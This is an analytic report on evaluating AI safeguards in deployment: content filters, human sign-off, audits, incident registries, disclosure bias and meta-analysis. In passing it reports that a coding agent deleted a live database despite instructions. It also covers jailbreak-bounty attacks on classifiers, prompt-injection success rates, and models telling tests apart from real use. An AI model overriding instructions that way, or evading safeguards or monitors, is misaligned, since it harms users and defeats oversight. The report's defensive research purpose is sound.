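# Combining Evidence from Different Deployments to Judge Whether AI Safeguards Work

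## What would show that an AI safeguard works in use?

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Developers build some safeguards into their products. The companies and public bodies that use those products add others, such as a rule that a person must approve each decision. Much of the evidence on how safeguards perform outside the laboratory comes from developers' own reports, incident registries, field studies and case studies of single organisations. These sources cover different systems, users and threats, and their authors count different things. Whether they can together support the causal claim that a safeguard reduced harm, and would do so again elsewhere, depends first on what "works" means.

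A chatbot's filter may be a small model that scans every user message and every draft reply, and blocks those it scores as dangerous. An engineer who says the filter works usually means that it catches most dangerous messages and lets nearly all harmless ones through. A police force would mean that fewer people get usable help with a crime. The filter can have an excellent catch rate without reducing that number, if the people it blocks find the same help on another service.

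In a hypothetical benefits office, software recommends which payments to stop, and an official must sign each recommendation before it takes effect. This safeguard works if the official notices and rejects wrong recommendations. An official who signs every recommendation within four seconds follows the procedure but doesn't stop any of the wrong ones.

An audit prevents harm less directly. Suppose that outside reviewers examine the algorithm a city uses to select households for fraud inspections, find that it selects households in one district far too often, and publish their findings. The audit has not yet changed any decisions. It works only if the city then retrains the algorithm, drops it or uses it differently, which may happen a year later and partly for other reasons.

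### The basic terms

Some of the literature defines safeguards as measures that work. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", so an action that fails to do this would not count as a mitigation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, instead defines its "frontier mitigations" by their goal. This definition is more useful for finding out whether a measure works, because a measure can count as a mitigation before anyone knows whether it reduces risk.

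A *deployment report* is any record of how an AI system and its safeguards behaved in real use, whether or not harm occurred. Examples include a month of uneventful filter logs and the investigation of a disaster. The *outcome* is whatever the safeguard is meant to change. For the benefits office, this might be the number of people who wrongly lose a payment. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same deployment without the safeguard, which here means the same office, caseload and software without sign-off. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the evidence has to come from a substitute, such as a similar office without sign-off or the same office a year earlier.

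A *mechanism* is the process by which a safeguard changes what people or systems do, and so changes the outcome. *Context* means the conditions of a deployment that determine whether the mechanism operates. For example, the mechanism might be that the trained official compares the recommendation with the claimant's file and spots a mismatch. The context includes the time available per case, access to the file, and how superiors react when officials disagree with the software. Without access to the file, the safeguard is still formally in place, but this mechanism cannot operate.

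### Test results and effects in use

Tests yield the field's most precise numbers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test individual safeguards, for example by measuring a classifier's precision (the share of flagged messages that are dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous messages that it flags). They also attack all the safeguards together, using in-house teams, hired specialists or public bounties. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, withstood thousands of hours of such attacks.

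Testing a safeguard against a set of attacks measures how often it responds correctly to those attacks. Its effect in use also depends on how many people attempt them, how hard they try, and what they could have done without the AI. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report, a recurring assessment that independent experts write for policymakers, reports that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The figures come from developers and cover models released up to July 2025. That success rate could result in a great deal of harm or almost none, depending largely on whether the model can only write text back to the attacker or can also send payments.

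The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that findings may depend significantly on how closely test conditions match deployment, including financial incentives and rate limits. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimate of risk errs on the high side. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests still don't estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents. They also have little bearing on the benefits office, where the risk comes from a tired official rather than an attacker.

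The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models also increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. The report is discussing whole AI systems, but a safeguard that monitors a model has the same problem whenever the model behaves differently under test.

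### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who writes that a safeguard worked may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Filter on a chatbot | Official who signs | Audit of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard acted | A log entry for the blocked message | A record of the rejected recommendation | A finding delivered to the city |
| It prevented harm here | Grounds to think that the chatbot would have given usable help, and that the user did not get it elsewhere | Proof that the recommendation was wrong and that no later check would have caught it | Documents that tie a change in the algorithm to the audit, and fewer wrongful inspections afterwards |
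| It reduces harm on average | Rates of harm in comparable traffic with and without the filter | Rates of wrong decisions in comparable offices with and without sign-off | Outcomes in audited agencies and in comparable unaudited ones |
| It reduces harm through this mechanism, under these conditions | Evidence that separates blocking from deterrence | Evidence that officials read the files, and that the effect fades when they lack the time | Evidence that the finding reached someone with the power to act, and that audits without such a reader change little |

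A company that reports how many messages its filter blocked has shown only that the filter acted. The count can even rise because the filter has become worse and blocks harmless messages more often.

To say that a safeguard prevented harm in a particular case is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with the safeguard and Y(0) for the outcome without it. If 1 stands for harm and 0 for no harm, the safeguard prevented harm in a case when Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so the other has to be inferred. Sometimes there is fairly strong support for the inference. For example, an engineer can replay a blocked message to the same model with the filter off and read the reply. This gives good evidence of what the chatbot would have written, but the engineer can still only guess what the user would have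 done with it.

The claim about averages compares the mean outcome with the safeguard, Y(1), to the mean outcome without it, Y(0), over a stated set of occasions. It can be tested without judging what the safeguard did in any single case, and it counts the harm a safeguard causes as well as the harm it prevents. An official who rejects ten wrong recommendations and twelve right ones prevents ten errors but causes twelve, leaving the office with two more errors overall. Testing the claim requires a comparison group that would have had about the same outcomes if neither group had the safeguard. Such groups are hard to find. For example, an office that introduces sign-off after a scandal differs in many ways from one that never had a scandal.

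An average effect can also fail to match any actual deployment. Suppose that sign-off halves wrongful stops where officials have twenty minutes per case and has no effect where they have two. If the two kinds of office are equally common and start from the same error rate, the average reduction is a quarter, which neither kind achieves. A manager setting up a new office needs to know that the effect depends on how much time officials have per case.

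That is why the claim about mechanism and conditions is the strongest of the four, and the most useful to someone working on another deployment. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a governance framework that would similarly require regulators to specify, for each harm, the causal pathway, how effects vary between contexts, and what evidence would distinguish competing causal accounts. In the filter's case, if it works by blocking dangerous requests, attempts should stay level while completed ones fall. If users give up because they fear losing their accounts, the attempts themselves should fall. The difference matters for the next deployment because this deterrent should weaken wherever accounts are free and anonymous.

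### How much anyone knows about effects in use

Evidence for the claim about averages is thin. In the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harm is often uncertain and varies across time and applications. They attribute this partly to the pace of development, which makes realistic evaluation and systematic data collection difficult, and also point to a shortage of shared metrics. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own AI risk management, few of which systematically check whether their documented controls correspond to real-world outcomes. Other studies they cite found that even leading firms often have no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documentation. This is a serious problem for causal claims because, without that connection,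 it is hard to tell an incident that a safeguard missed from one it could never have caught.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. They call human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but add that people tend to trust AI output more than they should ("automation bias") and often cannot decide fast enough. On audits, they discuss developers rather than cities, and report that there are not yet any standardised external audits of whether AI companies keep to their own safety frameworks. They also warn, in the same chapter as their favourable view of filters, that evidence on safeguards across diverse real-world uses is limited. That view is therefore best read as a judgement about what filters can do, not as an estimate of how much harm they prevent in any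 given deployment.

That edition covers evidence published before December 2025. An assessment from July 2026 gives no reason to change the overall conclusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found dozens of governance instruments in use across jurisdictions, but concluded that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured and that evaluation methods are underdeveloped. These findings apply only roughly to safeguards, because "governance instruments" is a wider category. The panel plans a brief on how to evaluate such instruments, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

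Expert opinions about safeguards are easier to collect than data on outcomes. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would do so, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would. For filtering of inputs and outputs, agreement ranged from 51% for negative effects on democratic processes to 84% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

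These percentages are the share of experts who agreed that a measure helps, so a figure of 84% does not mean that filtering removes 84% of the risk. Two experts who agree may differ tenfold on how much a measure helps. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would execute it well, and that competent regulators would oversee it, so it held constant much of what varies between real deployments. Uuk and colleagues say that they measured perceived effectiveness, and they call for empirical evidence. Their results can still help researchers choose what to study. For instance, the spread in the ratings for filtering suggests the hypothesis that its effect depends on the threat.

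### Why single deployments matter, and why they resist combination

The most direct way to measure a safeguard's average effect would be a trial that randomly switches it on for some users and off for others. For severe harms, few people would accept leaving a group without the safeguard. Rare harms also require very large trials. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm and a filter halves that rate, a trial with conventional settings (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect) would need roughly 47 million conversations in each group. The largest chatbot services have that much traffic, but someone would still have to trace harm that may happen offline weeks later, when the developer may already have replaced the model. Trials are more practical for milder, more common outcomes, such as officials accepting wrong recommendations from an AI.

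For the rest, reports from single deployments are often the best evidence available. They describe real users working under real pressure. A good one also records, in order, what the software recommended, which documents the official opened, and what happened to the claimant. This gives direct evidence of how the safeguard works, which a trial that yields only two rates can't provide.

These reports are hard to combine because organisations measure different things, such as blocked messages or complaints, and face different threats, from careless employees to determined criminals. The same filter may be used with quite different models, and it can become less effective as attackers learn to evade it. Even when reports use the same terms, they may mean different things by them. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and found that the frameworks used "red teaming"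 and "risk management" to refer to different responsible actors, actions and ways of reducing risk.

Separating the effects of bundled safeguards is probably the hardest of these problems. Developers layer safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, and a deployment report usually describes their combined result. Suppose a model's training leads it to refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and a filter on its own would block 90 of the same 100. If the two fail independently, adding the filter reduces the number that get through from 5 to 0.5 on average. If the phrasings that defeat the training also defeat the filter, all 5 still get through. The filter's block rate alone doesn't show which case applies. Developers also don't choose safeguards at random. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models with stronger trained-in restraint may need fewer restrictions on access. A deployment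 with few safeguards may therefore have a good record because its model needed few, and a simple comparison with well-protected deployments would then understate what the safeguards do.

Three methods can help people use reports from different deployments. In meta-analysis, researchers convert each report into an effect size, which measures how much the safeguard changed the outcome. They then compute a weighted average of the effect sizes and a measure of how much they vary between deployments. In realist synthesis, researchers use the reports, especially the disagreements between them, to work out which mechanism operates in which context. In case-based reasoning, a decision-maker finds the past cases most similar to a new deployment and adapts their lessons to account for the differences.

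## What do today's deployment records contain, and what do they leave out?

These methods can use only what the reports record. Much of the public record comes from developers describing their own safeguards and from outside curators who collect incidents from news stories, security advisories and court papers. Developers can see most of the traffic that passes through their safeguards but choose which figures to publish, while curators see none of that traffic and depend on what others disclose. Both kinds of record often lack a usable *denominator*, the number of times a safeguard could have acted, which is needed to turn counts of successes and failures into rates.

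### A developer's report on its own filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, is a detailed example of a developer's report. It describes a filter meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All the authors work at Anthropic, which sells access to Claude and so gains commercially if customers believe that the filter is cheap, unobtrusive and secure.

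The filter has two stages. As Claude writes a reply, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The first stage is a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage, where a separate classifier (a small Claude model with extra training) reads the user's message and the reply together. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them.

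From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment. A shadow deployment normally scores live traffic without acting on it, so the results are best read as what the filter would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The filter needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which one large classifier read every exchange. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the filter adds computing equal to roughly 1% of what it takes to run the larger Claude Opus 4.0.

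To measure protection, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could defeat the filter. Participants received eight questions about such weapons and tried to find a single method that would make Claude answer all of them. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, but nobody found a method that worked on all eight. One method, which took 30 hours to find, counted as a high-risk vulnerability because it produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

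The 0.05% refusal rate mainly describes how much the filter inconveniences its users. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, including any dangerous ones that the filter caught. A filter that refuses 500 queries in a million could be blocking only harmless questions, only dangerous ones, or a mix. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged queries were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through. A low refusal rate alone isn't evidence of protection, since a filter that is switched off refuses 0% of queries.

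The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that an earlier paper gave for the first generation of the filter to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own implementation of that generation refused 0.073% in production, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. It is also unclear whether the 0.05% covers the whole month, because the main text links it to the shadow deployment, while an appendix caption links the refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

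The protection figure comes from a test and rests on one successful attack in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The previous generation of the filter had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand. If the new filter were no stronger than the old one, testers would find 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the two sets of testers are equally skilled. It also ignores that Anthropic replaced four of the eight test questions and raised the top bounty to $35,000. The new filter is probably stronger, but these counts can't show by how much.

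Results also depend on who is attacking. For one intermediate version, no bounty participant found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Neither figure measures harm prevented in use, because the paper doesn't report how many people sought such help that month or what would have happened without the filter. The closest result Anthropic has published comes from a test of the first-generation filter, which reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

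The shadow deployment could have supplied part of what is missing. In every million queries, the second stage cleared about 54,500 of the exchanges that the probe had escalated. Reviewers could have read a sample of these to estimate how many dangerous exchanges the second stage wrongly cleared. To estimate how many the probe missed, they would also have needed a sample of the 945,000 it never escalated. Dangerous exchanges should be much rarer there, so that sample would have to be far larger.

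### Other developer reports from 2026

Other developers' reports have similar gaps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a comparable design for the models Google sells, in which a probe passes doubtful cases to a language model that takes more compute to run. The paper evaluates the design by its false positive and false negative rates on datasets, so this evidence also comes from tests.

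In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5. Since the model's launch, the filter had blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for harmful requests missed before or after the change. On Anthropic's account, the change mostly spared people with harmless questions, so the drop in handovers does not mean an equal drop in threats stopped.

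Counts of enforcement actions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition of the same page gave 1.45 million for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection, or a few operators who open new accounts in bulk after every ban. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need at least the number of active accounts and an estimate of how many broke the rules undetected.

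Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. This is not the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. Those who did may have been more likely to be innocent than those who didn't, but some innocent users may have moved to another service instead of appealing.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse in its safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report, in the same month as the Fable 5 update. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic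 later had one of its models review every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing.

A period without the safeguard could serve as the baseline for a causal comparison. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the newer filter would have refused about 66,500 of those exchanges, whereas the review left only 62 transcripts that neither staff nor planned tests explained. This difference does not show that nearly all refusals are false alarms, because contractors doing paid tasks differ from the public, the newer filter covers more than biology, and the review looked only for high-risk cases and may have missed some. A fairer comparison would apply the same review to the same contractors' traffic after April 2026, with the filters on.

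An analyst who counted those 133 million exchanges as protected traffic would also have used the wrong denominator, because the filters could not act on them. The gap was still open in December 2025, when Anthropic was testing its new filter on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that configuration errors can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the main worry is other gaps of the same kind. If so, a deployment report should state how much traffic the safeguard actually covered and how that was checked.

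### The Agent Incident Registry

Incident registries record events that somebody noticed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of events that involved AI agents, which are systems that can act through tools such as a browser or a database, and that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In one event, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. An alarming catalogue could help sell those products, although the authors warn readers not to infer failure rates from it.

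To build the registry, the team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vendors' advisories, academic demonstrations and the press, and found 602 candidates. They linked candidates that seemed to describe the same event, using shared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team excluded a further 52 leads without such support from the statistics. A second person checked all the records but could see the curator's labels, so the paper does not measure how often two independent coders would agree.

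This procedure keeps an event with many reports from being counted more than once. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show how many events were never disclosed. The number of records is also a poor measure of harm, because a campaign gets one record no matter how many victims it had.

The registry classifies events by how they became public. It lists 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in the wild and 92 safety failures, in which the system went wrong without an attacker. Someone suffered real harm in 179 of these 202 cases. Another 199 records come from responsible disclosure, mostly vulnerabilities that someone found and reported to the vendor, and 86 are research demonstrations. Only 5 of these 285 involved real harm. In total, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve real harm, but that share depends largely on how many researchers happened to publish vulnerabilities.

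A single publisher can noticeably change the figures. Kumar and colleagues focus much of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of these involve real harm. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share involving real harm to 31%, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

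In the same 336 records, more autonomous systems seem to do more harm. The share with real harm is 8% for both assistants and systems that need a person's approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The table below regroups the registry's counts by how the events became public. Each cell gives the number of records with real harm out of the total.

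| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the pattern disappears within the last two columns. Harm is common among attacks and safety failures at every level of autonomy, and rare among disclosures and demonstrations. The overall shares differ mainly because the mix of record types differs between levels. Over 90% of the records on assistants come from people who were looking for vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than half of those on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares from the full catalogue, giving each level the same mix of record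 types, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

Autonomy could still make a difference despite these adjusted shares. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also account for more safety-failure records, and a comparison within each type of record will hide that effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that sorting by disclosure type is not a causal adjustment. Measuring an effect would require data on comparable systems with different levels of autonomy, including how many tasks each performed.

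The registry has even less information on safeguards. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources don't report what happened to any control that was meant to prevent the event. The coders mark a safeguard as unknown when a source doesn't mention it, since it may still have existed. For most incidents, then, a reader can't tell whether a safeguard failed, was missing, or limited the damage. The paper leaves control outcomes out of its statistical analysis for this reason, and adds that controls that work are seldom reported.

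The records are more useful for finding what tests omit. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of which caused real harm. An agent could pass the whole test and still delete a customer's database unprompted. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a type of failure occurs, so this conclusion doesn't need a denominator.

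### How disclosure distorts a failure rate

*Disclosure selection* is distortion that arises because some events are much more likely than others to become public. The owner of a deleted database may complain and a journalist may report it, while an attempt that a safeguard stops is usually recorded only in a log.

Selective reporting can make a safeguard appear to fail far more often than it does. Suppose a safeguard stops 9,500 of 10,000 attempts, so it fails 5% of the time. If 10% of the failures become public but only 0.2% of the successes do, the public record will contain 50 failures and 19 successes. The failure rate calculated from those 69 cases would be 72%.

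The odds of failure in the public record equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the disclosure rate for failures to that for successes. Here the true odds are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A failure is 50 times as likely as a success to become public, so the public odds are 50 to 19. Collecting more cases doesn't reduce the error. With ten times as many attempts, the record would contain 500 failures and 190 successes, and its failure rate would still be 72%.

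The next table varies the constructed example. All its rows assume 10,000 attempts.

| Constructed case | True failure rate | Public failures | Public successes | Failure rate in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Weaker safeguard, same disclosure | 20% | 200 | 16 | 93% |
| Original safeguard, and a new law makes half of all failures public | 5% | 250 | 19 | 93% |
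| Original safeguard, and only successes become public | 5% | 0 | 19 | 0% |

In the second and third rows, the public record shows the same failure rate for different reasons. In one case the safeguard is four times as likely to fail, and in the other a law has made failures more visible. A registry whose reported failure rate rises each year could reflect either. An analyst who knew the two disclosure rates could calculate the true failure rate, but finding them would require the missing logs. Statistical corrections for unpublished results have a similar problem because they depend on assumptions about how results reach the public.

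The last row resembles what can happen when a developer decides which cases to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic released a report on attempts to misuse its models. The company said the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*). In one case its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily. That is good evidence that the safeguard acted, though the applicant may have finished the application without Claude. Ortutay notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it an added reason to appear vigilant. But the company had published the contractor episode a month before the report, so its disclosures aren't limited to successes.

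Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also tries to measure "uplift", which it describes as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. That would measure the AI's effect rather than a safeguard's. Attackers could get a lot of uplift from a model even though its filter prevented even more, or get very little because they never needed help.

Kumar and colleagues point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme run by NASA, whose managers state that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often a problem occurs. Pilots' reports are still useful for learning how things go wrong. Reports on AI incidents can serve the same purpose, but dividing one count of these reports by another does not give a failure rate.

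### Why fuller records are hard to produce

The obvious remedy is for organisations to record every attempt and its outcome. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that sells no AI products, but many of the people it consulted have commercial interests, including model developers and computing providers. The agency reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often each difficulty occurs.

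Deployment records may not show whether each output was correct or harmful. Monitoring teams need reliable labels for this, which engineers call ground truth, but in live use these labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. In the hypothetical benefits office, a wrongly stopped payment may be discovered only after an appeal several months later. If the claimant never appeals, the office's records will show a correct decision. The official error rate could therefore fall because claimants had given up, even if officials were no better at checking the software.

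Participants also asked whether anyone had measured a baseline, meaning the normal performance against which to judge later changes. An office that begins recording errors on the day it introduces sign-off cannot tell whether sign-off reduced them. Developers face a related problem because they often replace models and add features. A change in the number of blocked requests might come from the filter, the new model or new users, and there may be no period when only one of these changed.

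The information that does exist is spread across several organisations. A developer may see requests to its model without knowing what a customer's application does with the answers, while the customer knows what happened next but can't inspect the model. Even within one company, parts of a system may keep separate logs that are difficult to join. Logs may also contain personal data that privacy law bars a company from sharing without consent. In the case of the benefits office, the software supplier may have the recommendation, the office may have the official's decision, and a tribunal may have the result of the appeal. Estimating the effect of sign-off requires all three records for the same claimant.

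Organisations also have weak incentives to assemble and publish such records. Monitoring costs money, and disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits. Rao and colleagues cite workshop comments that incentives to report incidents are lacking and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A company that carefully records and publishes its failures may appear worse than a competitor that doesn't look for any, which is one reason to be cautious about comparing developers by their incident counts.

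When companies don't report incidents, outsiders rely on the press. One workshop participant said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", and others asked where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. According to a paper in the agency's review, each incident database also uses its own criteria. The same event may therefore appear in one database, several, or none, for reasons that have little to do with its severity.

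Surveying users introduces another kind of selection. A participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Some harms may also go unnoticed by the people affected. If software wrongly lowers thousands of payments by a small amount, no single claimant may notice or report it. Detecting the error then requires comparing many decisions, which again requires records of the ordinary cases.

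A common reporting template would help with the scattered information and inconsistent criteria, because each organisation would know which facts to record. It would help less with establishing ground truth, because someone would still have to pay to check a sample of the decisions that nobody complained about.

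## Can results from different deployments be averaged?

If several organisations did keep full records, and each could report how often harm occurred with and without a safeguard, meta-analysis could combine their results. Medicine has some of the most detailed rules for meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out many of them in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

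This section uses a hypothetical example with invented numbers. Six sites, A to F, use AI to recommend decisions on claims and require an official to sign off on them. Each site has compared wrongful decisions under this rule with wrongful decisions on similar claims that the AI decided alone.

### Turning each report into an effect size

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the effect size is often the *risk ratio*, the rate of harm with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. A ratio below 1 means less harm with the safeguard. If Site A had 31 wrongful decisions in 10,000 claims with sign-off and 125 in 10,000 without it, its risk ratio would be about 0.25.

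The calculations use the natural logarithm of the ratio. On the ordinary scale, a halving of harm (from 1 to 0.5) looks smaller than a doubling (from 1 to 2), but their logarithms are equally far from zero. Each estimate also needs a standard error, which measures how far it would typically stray from the truth by chance. If a and c are the numbers of harmful outcomes with and without the safeguard, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of claims, then:

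SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

For site A this comes to 0.2. The constructed example gives all six sites that standard error, so they differ only in their results.

| Constructed site | Risk ratio for wrongful decisions | 95% interval for that site |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.33 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
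| F | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.63 |

Calculating a risk ratio from a report requires a denominator for each group and at least one harm across the two groups, since zero divided by zero is undefined. This seriously limits the use of risk ratios for the rarest and worst harms from AI, which most deployments will never record.

### Calculating the average

In the simplest version, each site's weight is the inverse of its squared standard error, so a site with half the standard error counts four times as much. With y for a site's log risk ratio, w for its weight and M for the average:

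wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²  and  M = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

Every constructed site has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, so M is the plain mean of the six logarithms, −0.61, which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.54. The standard error of M is √(1/Σwᵢ), or 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.64 for the risk ratio.

That interval assumes that sign-off has the same true effect everywhere and that the sites' results differ only by chance. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect analysis. The statistic Q tests the assumption by adding up the squared distances between the sites' results and the average, each multiplied by the site's weight:

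Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)²

If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of sites. Here that is 5, but Q is 56.8, a value that chance alone would produce less than once in a billion such sets. The true effects almost certainly differ between sites, which is what *heterogeneity* means. Two further statistics describe it:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

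I² (I-squared) is the share of the variation in the results that comes from real differences rather than chance, here 91%. τ² (tau-squared) is the variance of the true effects on the log scale, here 51.8/125 = 0.41. If Q is below k − 1, researchers set both to zero. Deeks and colleagues note that some other methods of estimating τ² perform better than this formula. The current default method in Cochrane's software also gives 0.41, because the six standard errors are equal.

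I² is a proportion, although people often read it as the amount of variation. If the sites' true effects were just as spread out but each site had a standard error of 0.6, I² would be about 54%. The square root of τ² would still be 0.64, because it is the standard deviation of the true effects themselves. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity*, a chapter on common errors in meta-analysis, similarly explains that for scores in a class, only the standard deviation and the prediction interval directly describe how much the scores vary.

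A random-effects analysis drops the assumption of a single true effect. It assumes that each site has its own effect, drawn from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and estimates the centre of that distribution. The weights become:

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The six weights are still equal, so the average remains 0.54, but its 95% interval widens to 0.32 to 0.93. If one site had a standard error of 0.1, it would have four times the weight of each of the others in a fixed-effect analysis but only 7% more here. Thousands of extra claims at one site add little information about the effect at the others. The change in weights can be smaller in real data. In a Cochrane workshop example with five studies of organised inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise study's share of the total weight falls from 39% to 34%.

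### Why a favourable average gives a poor forecast

A manager who is thinking of introducing sign-off at a seventh site wants to know what it would do there. The *prediction interval* gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable deployment is expected to fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

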